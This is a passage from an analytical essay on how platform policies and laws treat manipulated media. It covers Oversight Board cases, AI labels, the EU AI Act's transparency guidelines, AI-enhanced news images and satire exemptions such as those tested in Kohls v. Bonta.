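A rule covering all editing also covers common political tactics, as another Pelosi video from 2019 shows. The day after her speech, Trump tweeted about 30 seconds of pauses and stumbles that someone had cut together from a 21-minute news conference. The montage was unflattering and arguably misleading, but politicians' opponents have made such compilations for decades. Facebook's 2020 ban avoided the problem by exempting videos that only cut or reordered words. Twitter's rule did cover such edits, so its staff could have had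 to decide whether the montage was a deceptive alteration or ordinary political criticism.

### The looped Biden clip

In October 2022, President Biden voted in the US midterm elections alongside his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers. He placed hers above her chest, where she had told him to put it, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone then made a seven-second clip that repeated the moment his hand touched her chest, so that he appeared to be groping her.

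Posts with the clip went viral in January 2023. That May, a Facebook user posted it with a sexually explicit song and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile". This copy had about 30 views and no shares. Another user reported it as hate speech, but Meta's system closed the report without a review. When that user appealed, a human reviewer left the post up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board.

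Meta still had a version of its 2020 ban, but Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* gives two reasons why the ban did not cover the clip. The clip was not made with AI, and it showed Biden doing something he had not done, while the ban covered only videos that showed people saying things they had not said. Meta accepted that the editing had distorted what happened.

On 5 February 2024 the Board agreed that the post did not break the rule, but called the rule "too narrow to meet any conceivable objective". Meta had also published the rule in two places with different wording. One version was garbled and, read literally, banned videos that would mislead people into thinking AI had made them.

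The Board rejected the AI requirement. The experts it consulted agreed that other kinds of altered content were more common at the time, since most phones come with editing features, and not necessarily less misleading. They were almost unanimous that the rule should be "agnostic" about technique. The Board added that it wasn't technically feasible, especially at scale, to distinguish AI content from genuine recordings or from content altered by other means. This last point is the most damaging to the AI-only rule, because the rule's main attraction is that it should be easier to apply.

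Meta told the Board that it limited the policy to speech because, in 2020, it considered videos of people talking the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. It also saw no sense in leaving out audio, which gives listeners fewer clues that it has been manipulated.

Most Board members thought the clip's editing was not disguised, because anyone could see that the footage was looping. A minority wanted the post removed even under the existing rules, because it presented false evidence of a serious crime. On the majority's view, even a rule covering every editing technique might not have applied to this clip if it required the alteration to be disguised. The Board's general reasoning supports a broader rule more than the clip does.

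The Board recommended that Meta extend the rule to audio, depictions of actions and every manipulation technique. It also wanted a single policy that specified which harms the rule was meant to prevent beyond people being misled, such as interference with the right to vote. Finally, it wanted Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, and to attach the label to the media itself and every identical copy.

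In April 2024 Meta said it was implementing all three in full. That overstates what it did on technique, because the standard label still depended on AI. Content altered in other ways could get only the high-risk label, which Meta "may" apply when content poses a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. An obviously looped clip with 30 views would probably have received neither label. On harms, Meta pointed to the same wording about deceiving the public, which hardly identifies a harm beyond people being misled.

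Meta supported the change with a survey of more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, in which 82% favoured warning labels on AI-generated content that shows people saying things they did not say. The question was about AI, so we can't tell from the result whether people would want the same warning on a slowed or looped video.

### Genuine footage with a false story

Extending a rule from AI to all editing still leaves out miscaptioned media, which is easy to produce and can be very persuasive. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a paper on tools for checking miscaptioned images, describes authentic photographs as unusually effective at conveying false claims because they lend the claims legitimacy. Even a perfect AI detector would not help. *MIC* (2026), a paper on AI-generated images that contradict the claims they accompany, points out that most detection methods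 test whether AI made an image, not whether the image fits the claim.

X's 2023 rule directly covered false context, but X was more cautious about acting on it than on edited media. X said it "may not" act when it could not reliably tell whether someone had altered a file, and "will not" act when it could not tell whether the context was false. That caution is sensible, since judging the context means establishing what really happened, and the file may not show that.

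Such posts still spread after X adopted the clause. ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center examined the first month of the Israel-Hamas war, which began about six months later. They collected more than 200 claims that fact-checkers had found misleading, all based on out-of-context, outdated or manipulated media, and searched X for posts by verified accounts that repeated them. They found 2,000 posts, with half a billion views in total.

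Meta's manipulated-media rules have no equivalent clause, and the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, from November 2025, shows how much can then depend on a small edit. In March 2025, Philippine authorities arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and sent him to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. Days later, a video circulating on Facebook appeared to show his supporters rallying there. The footage was genuine, but it came from an unrelated protest in Serbia, and Serbian flags were visible in the crowd. Someone had added the word "Netherland" on screen, audio of people chanting "Duterte!", and the patriotic Tagalog song "Bayan Ko". The original post had about 100,000 views.

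The Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up, but held that it should have carried the High Risk label, which is reserved for "digitally created or altered" media. The Board considered the footage digitally altered because sound and text had been added. If the poster had left the sound alone and put the same lie in the caption, Meta presumably could not have applied the label, even though viewers would have formed much the same false belief. The Board's reading also makes the alteration test very easy to meet. A holiday video with a song and "Best day ever!" across the picture is digitally altered in the same sense, so only the requirement of a high risk of deception excludes it from the label.

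Meta had not applied the label because only its in-house policy teams can do so and nobody had referred the post to them. It also argued that the Philippine midterm elections were two months away, which left time for others to correct the falsehood. The Board replied that the arrest of a former head of state was itself a critical event. It found no basis for Meta's reasoning in the published policy and concluded that the rules covered much less in practice than their wording suggested.

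Fact-checking, Meta's other way of dealing with false context, also failed here. Meta's software had put the original post in the queue for fact-checkers, but they didn't get to it. They had already rated similar videos false, but those versions had the chanting without the song, so the matching software didn't treat this one as a copy. The Board considered the song a trivial difference, but accepted that software that ignored changes to the soundtrack might also label videos whose new audio debunked the original.

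Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025, updated February 2026) gives the company's response to the Board, which had asked it to explain its labels publicly, including what counts as a critical event. Meta declined to change the published text, saying that it already covered every situation where a label might apply and that critical events were only one factor. It promised more detailed internal guidance on what counts as a matter of "public importance". This may make Meta's reviewers more consistent, but users still can't find out how Meta decides on labels.

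### How much each rule would cover

Chrysidis and colleagues provide the best recent measure of how common each technique is. They used keywords to find notes about images or video among the Community Notes written on misleading posts between January 2021 and January 2026. After dropping posts that were no longer accessible, they had about 66,000 note-post pairs for images and 86,000 for video. They sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated media using keywords and a vision-language model, and settled disagreements by majority vote. In a manual check of 600 pairs, people agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

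| If a rule covered | Share of misleading images | Share of misleading videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated media only | 16.3% | 12.8% |
| AI-generated and edited media | 39.6% | 22.1% |
| AI-generated, edited and miscaptioned media | 99.8% | 97.7% |

The second and third rows add up the shares that Chrysidis and colleagues report for each category. The small remainder consists of ambiguous cases. The figures are the most a rule could cover before adding conditions about harm or who is misled.

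For images, extending an AI-only rule to all editing would more than double its coverage. For video, it would add only about nine percentage points, and the rule would still miss more than three quarters of the misleading videos because they were miscaptioned. At least on X, whether a video rule covers false context matters more than whether it covers all editing or only AI.

These totals understate AI's current share because they cover five years in which it was rising. The number of notes about AI-generated media climbed steadily, and notes about AI video jumped after the release of the generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. Miscaptioned posts are slightly more likely to attract several notes, so counting pairs also lowers AI's share, but only by a percentage point or two. A bigger limitation is that the data cover only what X's volunteers noticed and chose to write about. The European fact-checkers'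 figure for February 2026 is similar, at 17%, but isn't directly comparable because it also counts articles about text.

The number of posts is also an imperfect guide to how many people see them. Chrysidis and colleagues defined a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the viral posts as among all the misleading posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Miscaptioned media were slightly under-represented. If those ratios held across the whole period, AI would account for roughly a quarter of the viral images and a sixth of the viral videos. AI therefore matters more than the raw counts suggest, but most of the viral posts would still involve other techniques.

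An AI-only rule also covers a lot of content that does little damage. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 cases had no or very limited potential to cause harm, for instance because the subject was trivial or few people believed the claim. Fact-checkers had thought all of these worth investigating, so the proportion of low-harm cases is probably higher for AI content in general.

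### Different rules for AI and for deception

X has both kinds of rule: a general policy on deceptive media and an AI-only rule on war videos. The war-video rule had an obvious gap from the start. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, pointed out that viral hoaxes about the war had also used out-of-context videos and video-game footage. Gizmodo reported that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had shared game footage and then deleted the post. Game footage is synthetic media in the broad sense, because software generates it, but it does not come from the generative AI tools that X's rule was aimed at.

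The Oversight Board has also moved towards two sets of rules. In 2024 it told Meta not to treat deepfakes differently from other altered content. In March 2026 the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* recommended a separate standard for AI-generated content, covering provenance data, labels and disclosure by users. The two positions are compatible. The Board argued that many people use AI without intending to deceive, so rules for identifying AI content do not belong in a policy on misinformation. Khaled Mansour, one of the Board's co-chairs, wrote in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that the use of AI is not enough reason by itself to restrict speech. In May, Meta declined to create the separate standard.

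It seems right to me in principle for platforms to tell viewers when AI was used to make something, and to restrict media that is likely to cause harm by deceiving people, whatever technique was used.

It works only if the platform enforces both halves. The Board left photographs out of its 2024 recommendation partly because it feared that if Meta labelled only a small portion of altered media, people would trust the rest. Labelling AI videos carries the same risk if slowed or miscaptioned videos next to them have no label.

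## Deciding how much alteration counts

A rule on manipulated media needs a way to exclude trivial edits. Facebook's 2020 ban did this by covering only videos edited "beyond adjustments for clarity or quality". The phrase was reasonable when those adjustments mostly meant brightening a picture, removing grain or sharpening edges.

A test based on the purpose of an edit works less well now, partly because phone cameras and photo software use AI for routine edits, so the use of AI no longer suggests that an edit is unusual. The bigger difficulty is that AI can make a picture clearer by inventing detail. A traditional sharpening filter increases the contrast along edges that the camera recorded. A generative model can take a face twenty pixels wide and add eyelashes, wrinkles and a hairline that look plausible but may be wrong. The editor wants clarity in both cases, so the test can't distinguish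 between them.

### The "Made with AI" label

Meta ran into the first of these problems in May 2024, as soon as it began applying its "Made with AI" label. It relied on provenance data to find AI content automatically. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, quotes Meta as saying it was building tools to read the "AI generated" information in two standards, IPTC's own and C2PA, which underlies Content Credentials.

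Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, why a photo he had taken of Mount Fuji was labelled "Made with AI" when he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. It turned out he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative AI tool. The photography site PetaPixel then tested the labelling in *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). Its reporter removed a speck from a photo of Istanbul's Galata Tower with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that replaces a selected area with AI-generated pixels, and Instagram labelled the photo. Removing the speck with three older Photoshop tools gave the same result, but Instagram added no label.

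Other complaints involved equally ordinary edits. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reports that one photographer had run pictures through an AI noise-removal program. SK321's post on Adobe's user forum, *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill* (2024), describes using Generative Fill to extend backgrounds slightly so that photos would fit Instagram's preferred shape. Instagram labelled those photos too, and offered no way to remove the label.

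A month later, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reported a more thorough test, in which the label depended little on the size of the edit. Generative Fill triggered it whether the reporter removed a speck or replaced a dog with a kitten. Photoshop's AI tool for replacing the whole sky did not trigger it, and neither did Generative Remove, which the reporter used to erase a lamppost. Generative Remove and Generative Fill ran on the same Adobe AI system, but Generative Fill added C2PA data to the file and Generative Remove, then in early access, did not. Pictures from the online version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, also went unlabelled. A picture from Meta's own generator lost its label when the reporter uploaded a screenshot of it, even though Meta's visible watermark was still in the corner.

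Meta has never fully explained its detection, so these tests are the best evidence of how it worked. They suggest that Instagram checked for a trace of certain software and labelled the whole picture if it found one. As a result, it labelled too many pictures by careful photographers and missed altered pictures that had been screenshotted. It is uncertain what triggered the label on a basketball picture that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had shot on film 40 years earlier. He suspected Adobe's cropping tool and the way he had flattened the image, according to *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’*.

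At the start of July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. According to Meta's account, summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, the old label had surprised creators who had made only minor AI edits. With the new wording, Meta no longer claimed that AI had made Souza's photograph, but the label was less informative. As the technology site Hypertext pointed out, it did not distinguish a fully generated image from a touched-up photo.

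In September 2024, Meta kept its "AI info" label on posts that it detected as AI-generated but moved the label into the post's menu if AI had only edited the content. Data Phoenix's *Meta is relocating the AI info label in AI-edited or modified images* objected that this treats extending the edge of a real photo the same as adding people who were never there. The objection is a good one. Few viewers will open a menu to find out whether a photo is misleading, and an edited photo can be more misleading than a generated one because most of it is real.

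Meta's written rules still set different thresholds for ordinary posts and advertisements. Meta does not require users to label AI images in ordinary posts. In advertisements, it labels images that generative AI has created or "significantly edited", and gives a generated background as an example of a significant edit. On its page for British users, Meta uses "materially edited" instead, with the same example.

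### The EU's line between editing and manipulation

The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, are the most detailed attempt to separate routine edits from manipulation. Companies that provide generative AI tools must mark the output in machine-readable form, and people who use the tools professionally must visibly label deepfakes, which have their own legal test. Platforms that only host the content have neither duty.

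The marking duty has exceptions for AI that assists with "standard editing" or does not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain both. Under them, editing stops being standard when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to start from them.

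The Commission's examples would settle most of the photographers' complaints from 2024. Tools need not mark a picture after minor cropping, noise removal, sharpening, colour correction, dust-spot removal, or "pixel filling" to fit a different shape of frame. They must mark it after replacing or substantially changing a face, or changing someone's body shape or skin colour. They must also mark it if removing or inserting an object or person changes the picture's meaning.

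The lists also show how much depends on that last condition. Lightening a picture is standard editing unless it is extreme enough to change the picture's message. "Minor adjustments to playback speed" are also standard, but slowing the mayor's speech until she seems drunk should not qualify. The AI Act would not apply anyway, because the poster used an ordinary video editor.

A person can usually apply the Commission's test to a single picture, but automating it will be harder. Photo-editing software can record that someone extended the frame, but it can't determine whether the extra strip of crowd makes a poorly attended rally look full. The safest course for a company is probably to mark everything made or edited with its generative tools, since the exceptions don't forbid extra marks. A platform that then turned every mark into a label would repeat Meta's mistake.

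In December 2026, social media users asked whether a photo of US congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father was AI-generated, because it had an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explained that the photo was real and that someone had altered parts of it to protect the family's privacy. The Commission lists blurred faces and obscured backgrounds among the edits that need no mark.

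For visible labels, the Commission also considers context. It expects that removing a passer-by, or replacing the background of a product advertisement for aesthetic reasons, will rarely make a picture a deepfake. Substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph might do so, because readers rely on the photograph as a record of what was there.

### Icons for "generated" and "modified"

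A label can also show how much AI was involved. In 2024, one Instagram user suggested separate tags for "edited with AI" and "made with AI", according to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*. The EU nearly made a version of this compulsory for signatories of its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the labelling rules.

The first draft of the Code, in December 2025, would have required signatories to classify deepfakes as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". The second draft, in March 2026, proposed icons reading "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED". The final Code of 10 June dropped the compulsory classification, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), but kept three optional icons. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes when to use them:

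- The "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting.
- The "partially AI-modified" icon is for human-made content that AI has changed enough to make it a deepfake, such as a photo with a politician's face swapped in or an empty flat that AI has furnished.
- The basic icon shows only that AI was involved, and can go with a custom note such as "voices generated with".

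Signatories may design their own label instead of using the EU's icons, but it must include the letters "AI". The words "generated" and "modified" are only encouraged, according to an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird reported in PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026). The firm suggests one reason is that "generated" could imply that a work has no human author, which might weaken its copyright protection.

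This is a pity, because the Commission's user tests found that people noticed and understood the basic icon better when it came with a word such as "modified". The two categories leave gaps, though. An AI video with narration that a person wrote and recorded is neither fully generated nor a modified recording, so it would need the basic icon. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, a paper on the second draft, Sekwenz (2026) argued that cases such as beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps call for finer categories than "real" and "fake". "Modified" also covers a wide range of edits, although the EU icon is at least reserved for modifications that produce a deepfake or affect text on matters of public interest.

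### From a crop to full generation

To compare the rules, suppose a news site makes a series of edits to a photo of the mayor at the swimming pool. The table shows how the rules in force in late 2026 would probably treat each edit, assuming the site uses AI for everything except the crop. The YouTube column assumes the same edit is made to a video.

| Edit | Meta's AI info label | YouTube disclosure | TikTok label | EU machine-readable mark | EU visible label |
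|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | No | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Noise removal | In the menu, if Meta detects AI | No | Probably not | No | No |
| Background extension | In the menu, if Meta detects AI | Probably not | Unclear | No, if it only fills the frame | Rarely |
| Removed object | In the menu, if Meta detects AI | If the change is meaningful | Unclear | If it changes the meaning | If it makes the photo a deepfake |
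| AI-sharpened face | In the menu, if Meta detects AI | If the change is meaningful | Unclear | If the face changes substantially | If it makes the photo a deepfake |
| Full generation | On the post, if Meta detects AI | Yes, if photorealistic | Yes, if realistic | Yes | Yes, if it is a deepfake |

X isn't in the table because its general policy has no scale for the amount of alteration. It covers media that is deceptive and likely to cause harm, so a crop could break the rule and a fully generated picture could comply with it. The table also leaves out Meta's high-risk label, which doesn't depend on the size of the edit either.

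TikTok's entries are uncertain because its short rule covers AI or editing used "to realistically depict people or scenes" and sets no minimum amount of alteration. Read literally, the rule could include noise removal, which TikTok surely doesn't intend. Its 2024 guidelines were clearer because they defined a significant edit.

The order of the edits reflects how much new material they add but, as with the slowed speech, the amount added is a poor guide to how misleading an edit is. A crop adds nothing, but if the mayor lunged to catch a child who had slipped at the poolside, cropping out the child could make her appear to be staggering. Extending the background might add a few centimetres of tiles or another forty spectators. Erasing a litter bin is harmless unless the mayor is campaigning on her record of cleaning up the town.

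### When "enhancement" invents detail

The sharpened face is the hardest case in the series, because the person who asks for it may only want a clearer picture. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Bystander footage of the shooting was grainy, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame of it.

Lead Stories' *Flawed AI Enhanced Image of ICE Encounter with Alex Pretti* (2026) traced the picture to a frame one minute and three seconds into a video posted by Drop Site News, and laid the AI version over the original. In the AI version, an agent kneeling next to Pretti had no head or hands. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) reported that a leg had blended into a gun on the ground. PolitiFact found a SynthID watermark in the image, an invisible mark that Google's AI tools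 add, and thought a user might have asked an AI tool to "enhance" a screenshot.

The picture spread on Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads, and Senator Dick Durbin displayed it during a speech in the US Senate, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Agents really had surrounded and shot Pretti, so calling the picture a fake would have been misleading, but calling it a photograph would also have been wrong and could have given people a reason to doubt the genuine footage.

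Viewers who look closely can spot a missing head, but they may have no way to tell that a face is invented. After a federal immigration agent shot Renee Good, also in Minneapolis, users asked X's AI system, Grok, to reveal the agent's face, and it produced a picture of a different person. In September 2026, a sharp picture circulated of suspects arrested near RAF Fairford, an airbase in England. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) concluded that someone had probably made it from a blurry photo with OpenAI's tools. A viewer who thought they recognised one of those faces could have identified someone who was not there.

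In November 2026, a reporter for The Free Press posted a campaign event photo that she had "sharpened" with ChatGPT and treated the edit as unimportant, according to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. Under the EU guidelines, she might cite the exception for sharpening "for enhanced clarity", while a critic could cite the entry on substantial facial modification. To decide between them, someone would have to compare the edited photo with the original, which viewers usually don't have.

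### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold, such as labelling any use of AI, is the easiest to automate. It would have covered the Pretti image if the platforms had read its watermark. But it would also cover a growing share of ordinary photographs, so viewers would have little reason to pay attention to the label. In Partnership on AI's *How Google’s research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, Google recommends prominent labels where deception could do serious harm, but warns that a bare yes-or-no label about AI can make it harder for people to judge what to trust. A low threshold also penalises photographers who honestly leave the metadata intact, since others can avoid the label by uploading a screenshot.

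In 2024 Adobe argued that platforms should label only images that are wholly AI-generated, so that people would know a labelled picture was entirely fake, and should let viewers look up smaller edits in the Content Credentials. This high threshold would keep the label off photographers' edited pictures, but it would also exempt the Pretti image, every face swap and any generated scene with one real object in it. People who want to deceive would have an obvious way to avoid the label, and few viewers would look up the credentials of a picture they already believed.

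A graded scale is better than either if the grades depend on what changed. "Generated" and "modified" are a start, but a short description such as "background extended" or "face altered" would tell viewers much more. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the final EU Code encourages signatories to put this kind of detail in a second layer that opens when someone taps the label. The visible part has to stay short because people given too much information may ignore a warning, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, advised the drafters.

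For most edits, platforms could leave the details in the metadata and label the post only when the edit changes what viewers would believe about a person or event. AI-enhanced news images justify a stricter rule. People enlarge these images to see who was there and what they were holding, and those are the details the software is most likely to have made up. A platform that detects generative sharpening in a picture of a news event should disclose it on the post, even if the person who shared it only wanted a clearer view.

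## Deciding who would be misled, and exempting satire and parody

Even a completely fabricated video deceives nobody if every viewer can tell it is fake. Most of the platforms' rules therefore depend on how viewers would understand a post. Moderators have to predict this without asking the viewers, so they need some idea of who the viewers are and how easily they would be fooled.

### The viewer each rule imagines

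Facebook's 2020 ban covered content in which "an average person" would miss the editing and believe the false words. The other companies' rules were vaguer. YouTube's 2024 disclosure rule covered content that "a viewer could easily mistake" for something real, and TikTok's guidelines that year covered content that would lead "someone" to believe it. Read literally, TikTok's test is the strictest, since nearly any fake will fool someone. X bans inauthentic content that "may deceive people" but doesn't specify which people or how many.

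Two California laws from 2024 refer to a "reasonable person" rather than an average one, a term already used in other areas of law. Researchers could measure what the average viewer believes by showing a video to a few hundred people, but what a reasonable viewer believes depends partly on how much care people ought to take. If most people half-watch a clip and believe it, it has fooled the average person, but a judge might decide that a reasonable person would have noticed the word "parody" in the title.

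The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act assume a varied audience that includes people with low digital literacy. This standard protects more people but also covers more jokes that most viewers would understand.

Any test based on the average viewer ignores the minority who are fooled, which can be enormous on a large platform. A fake video that one viewer in ten believes doesn't fool the average viewer, but if it gets 100 million views, about ten million of them will leave someone with a false belief. It is also unclear which group's average to use. The average resident of the mayor's town has probably heard her speak and would find the slowed recording odd, while the average Facebook user has never heard of her. The best choice is probably the audience likely to see the post, but that audience changes once a post goes viral.

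### Visible flaws, disclaimers and absurdity

According to the Oversight Board's review of the looped Biden clip, Meta said it judged whether a video would mislead an average person by looking for visible signs of editing, such as unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation when someone turned their head, or a mouth out of sync with the sound. It also checked the caption for disclaimers such as "This video was created using AI". Meta assumed that a video was unlikely to mislead anyone if it was clearly parody or satire, or if it showed something impossible, such as a person surfing on the moon.

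Better AI generation weakens the first of these cues. In one sense the rule then works as intended, because it covers fakes without visible flaws, which are more likely to mislead people. But moderators also rely on flaws to recognise fakes. If they find none, they may conclude that the video is genuine and leave it alone. They are unlikely to be much better at spotting fakes than the people in Pavão's experiment, who barely beat guessing when they sorted difficult images into real and AI-generated.

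Disclaimers and absurdity don't depend on how good the generator is, but both can fail. A disclaimer in a caption is lost when someone downloads and reposts the video. Absurdity works as a test for videos of people surfing on the moon, but it is unreliable for political videos because viewers disagree about what a politician is capable of. Someone who already thinks the mayor drinks won't find a video of her slurring her words absurd.

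A video can also mislead people about an event even if they can see the editing. Most of the Board's members accepted that this could be true of the Biden clip, despite its obvious looping. A moderator who looks only for hidden editing would miss such a video.

### What a satire exemption depends on

Satirists often imitate their targets closely, so a rule against convincing fakes will cover some satire unless the rule exempts it. These exemptions differ in what a moderator has to establish.

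| Rule | Treatment of satire and parody | What a moderator or court must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Exempt | Whether the video is satire |
| X, April 2023 | Exempt unless it causes "significant confusion" about authenticity | How the audience reacts |
| X, April 2025 | No separate exemption, but users may share altered media "in non-deceptive ways" | How the user shared it |
| California's AB 2839 | Exempt if it carries a prescribed label | Whether it is satire and has the label |
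| California's AB 2655 | Exempt | Whether it is satire |
| EU AI Act | Still needs disclosure, but in a form that doesn't spoil the work | Whether the work is "evidently" satirical |

An exemption for satire could depend on what the creator intended. This would protect satirists whose jokes fool people by accident, but anyone caught spreading a fake could claim it was a joke. If the exemption depends on the content, moderators have to decide what counts as satire, and they may find it easier to see the humour in attacks on politicians they dislike. An exemption based on the audience's reaction avoids both problems but penalises skilled satirists, because more people will mistake a better imitation for the real thing.

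Professional fact-checkers have had trouble with this too. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), a court filing by a conservative legal group, describes how the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg", an article by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Snopes concluded that the story had no basis in fact and only later classified it as satire. The group uses the example to mock Snopes, but it may also be evidence that satire misleads people, since fact-checkers have little reason to check a joke unless some readers have taken it seriously.

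The signs that a video is a joke may be in the file itself, like a laugh track or an absurd picture, or around it, like a title, a caption or the account name. Signs around the file are easily lost when someone else posts the video. That person may not intend to deceive anyone and may assume that everybody gets the joke.

This creates a problem for platforms that label copies automatically. Meta told the Board that fact-checkers could rate either a video alone or a whole post, including its caption. If they rated the video, Meta's software labelled every near-identical copy, whatever the caption. If they rated the post, the software labelled only copies with a matching caption. If the clip is satire, the first method labels the comedian's own post even when it is clearly marked as satire, and the second misses reposts with a different caption. Fact-checkers had rated many posts containing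 the Biden clip, but always as whole posts, so their ratings did not apply to the copy that the Board reviewed.

Some evidence suggests that telling people something is a joke helps. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (2019), Garrett and Poulsen tested three kinds of warning on false political posts. A notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour reduced belief in the posts, especially among people inclined to believe them. They found no evidence that warnings from fact-checkers or other users helped. The experiment used written posts, and a cloned voice may be harder to dismiss. Still, the result suggests that satirists' own labels are worth preserving when someone reposts a clip.

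### The Harris parody advertisement

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan, uploaded "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to X and YouTube. The video imitated a campaign advertisement for Harris, then the US vice president and a candidate for president, with AI-generated narration in her voice. The fake Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that Joe Biden had "finally exposed his senility at the debate".

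Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day, calling it "amazing" and adding a laughing emoji but leaving out the word "parody". His post generated over 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which takes the figure from Kohls's complaint. Most people were therefore likely to see the video without its original title.

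Meta's cues would have given mixed results. The voice was convincing and Musk's post had no disclaimer, but few candidates would call themselves a diversity hire in their own advertisement. Most viewers who heard it all probably realised it was a joke. Under the "significant confusion" test that X then used, its staff would have had to estimate how many people were confused by a post from the company's owner.

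The wording X adopted in April 2025, which covers altered media "shared as authentic", would not have made this easier. Kohls clearly had not shared the video as authentic. Musk had not described it as genuine either, but a user who heard a realistic voice and saw no label could easily have assumed it was. X would have had to decide whether Musk's laughing emoji was enough to show that the post was a joke.

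### Why a parody label on the account doesn't help

X has detailed requirements for parody, but they apply to accounts. A parody, commentary or fan account must carry a label identifying it as one and must not use the same profile picture as the person it depicts. It must also include a term such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of its name and in its profile description.

Requiring parody accounts to identify themselves in their names helps against impersonation. Someone who replies to a fake account for the mayor can see from the name that she doesn't run it. But the requirement is meant to clarify who is behind an account, not whether a particular video is real. Kohls posted a parody of Harris from an account that didn't claim to be hers, so a label saying it wasn't hers would have added nothing. The same is true of the Babylon Bee, which publishes under its own name.

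An account's parody label doesn't carry over when someone downloads a clip and uploads it elsewhere. A mark inside the picture would remain, although a determined person could crop it out. X could require such a mark on realistic altered videos from parody accounts, but its published requirements don't mention one.

### Kohls v. Bonta

Two days after Musk's post, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an "ad" like this one "should be illegal". On 17 September 2024 he signed two bills on deceptive election media. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case summary by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Babylon Bee, X, the video platform Rumble and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who wanted to share political parodies, brought similar challenges, and the court combined the cases.

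AB 2839 barred people from knowingly and with malice distributing certain digitally created or modified content during the 120 days before an election. The ban covered content that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning, and "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Anyone who received such content could sue, even if it hadn't harmed them.

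Satire was allowed only if it carried a statement that it had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the statement had to stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest other text, so it would have filled the frame of Kohls's video.

Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 in October 2024, and on 29 August 2025 he ruled the whole law unconstitutional in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But under the First Amendment, a law that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available. He thought California had not seriously tried fact-checking, public education or narrower rules, such as a law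 limited to false statements about when and where to vote.

The state's arguments show how hard the "reasonable person" test is to apply. In 2024 its lawyers argued that a voter seeing the Harris video could have concluded that it was real. In 2025 they argued that the plaintiffs' parodies fell outside the law because they did not purport to be authentic records. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated this as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague. That seems reasonable, since the video had prompted the law.

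Mendez's reading of the test is also open to question. He found that the plaintiffs' videos fell within the definition because AI had reproduced the politicians' voices and because ordinary people had mistaken some of the videos for real ones. He added that content need only appear authentic "in some respect". But even when a voice sounds exactly like Harris's, the words can make it obvious that she never said them. The statute's test was whether a reasonable person would take the content for an authentic record, and a few confused viewers aren't enough to show that. His order gives no estimate of how many people were fooled.

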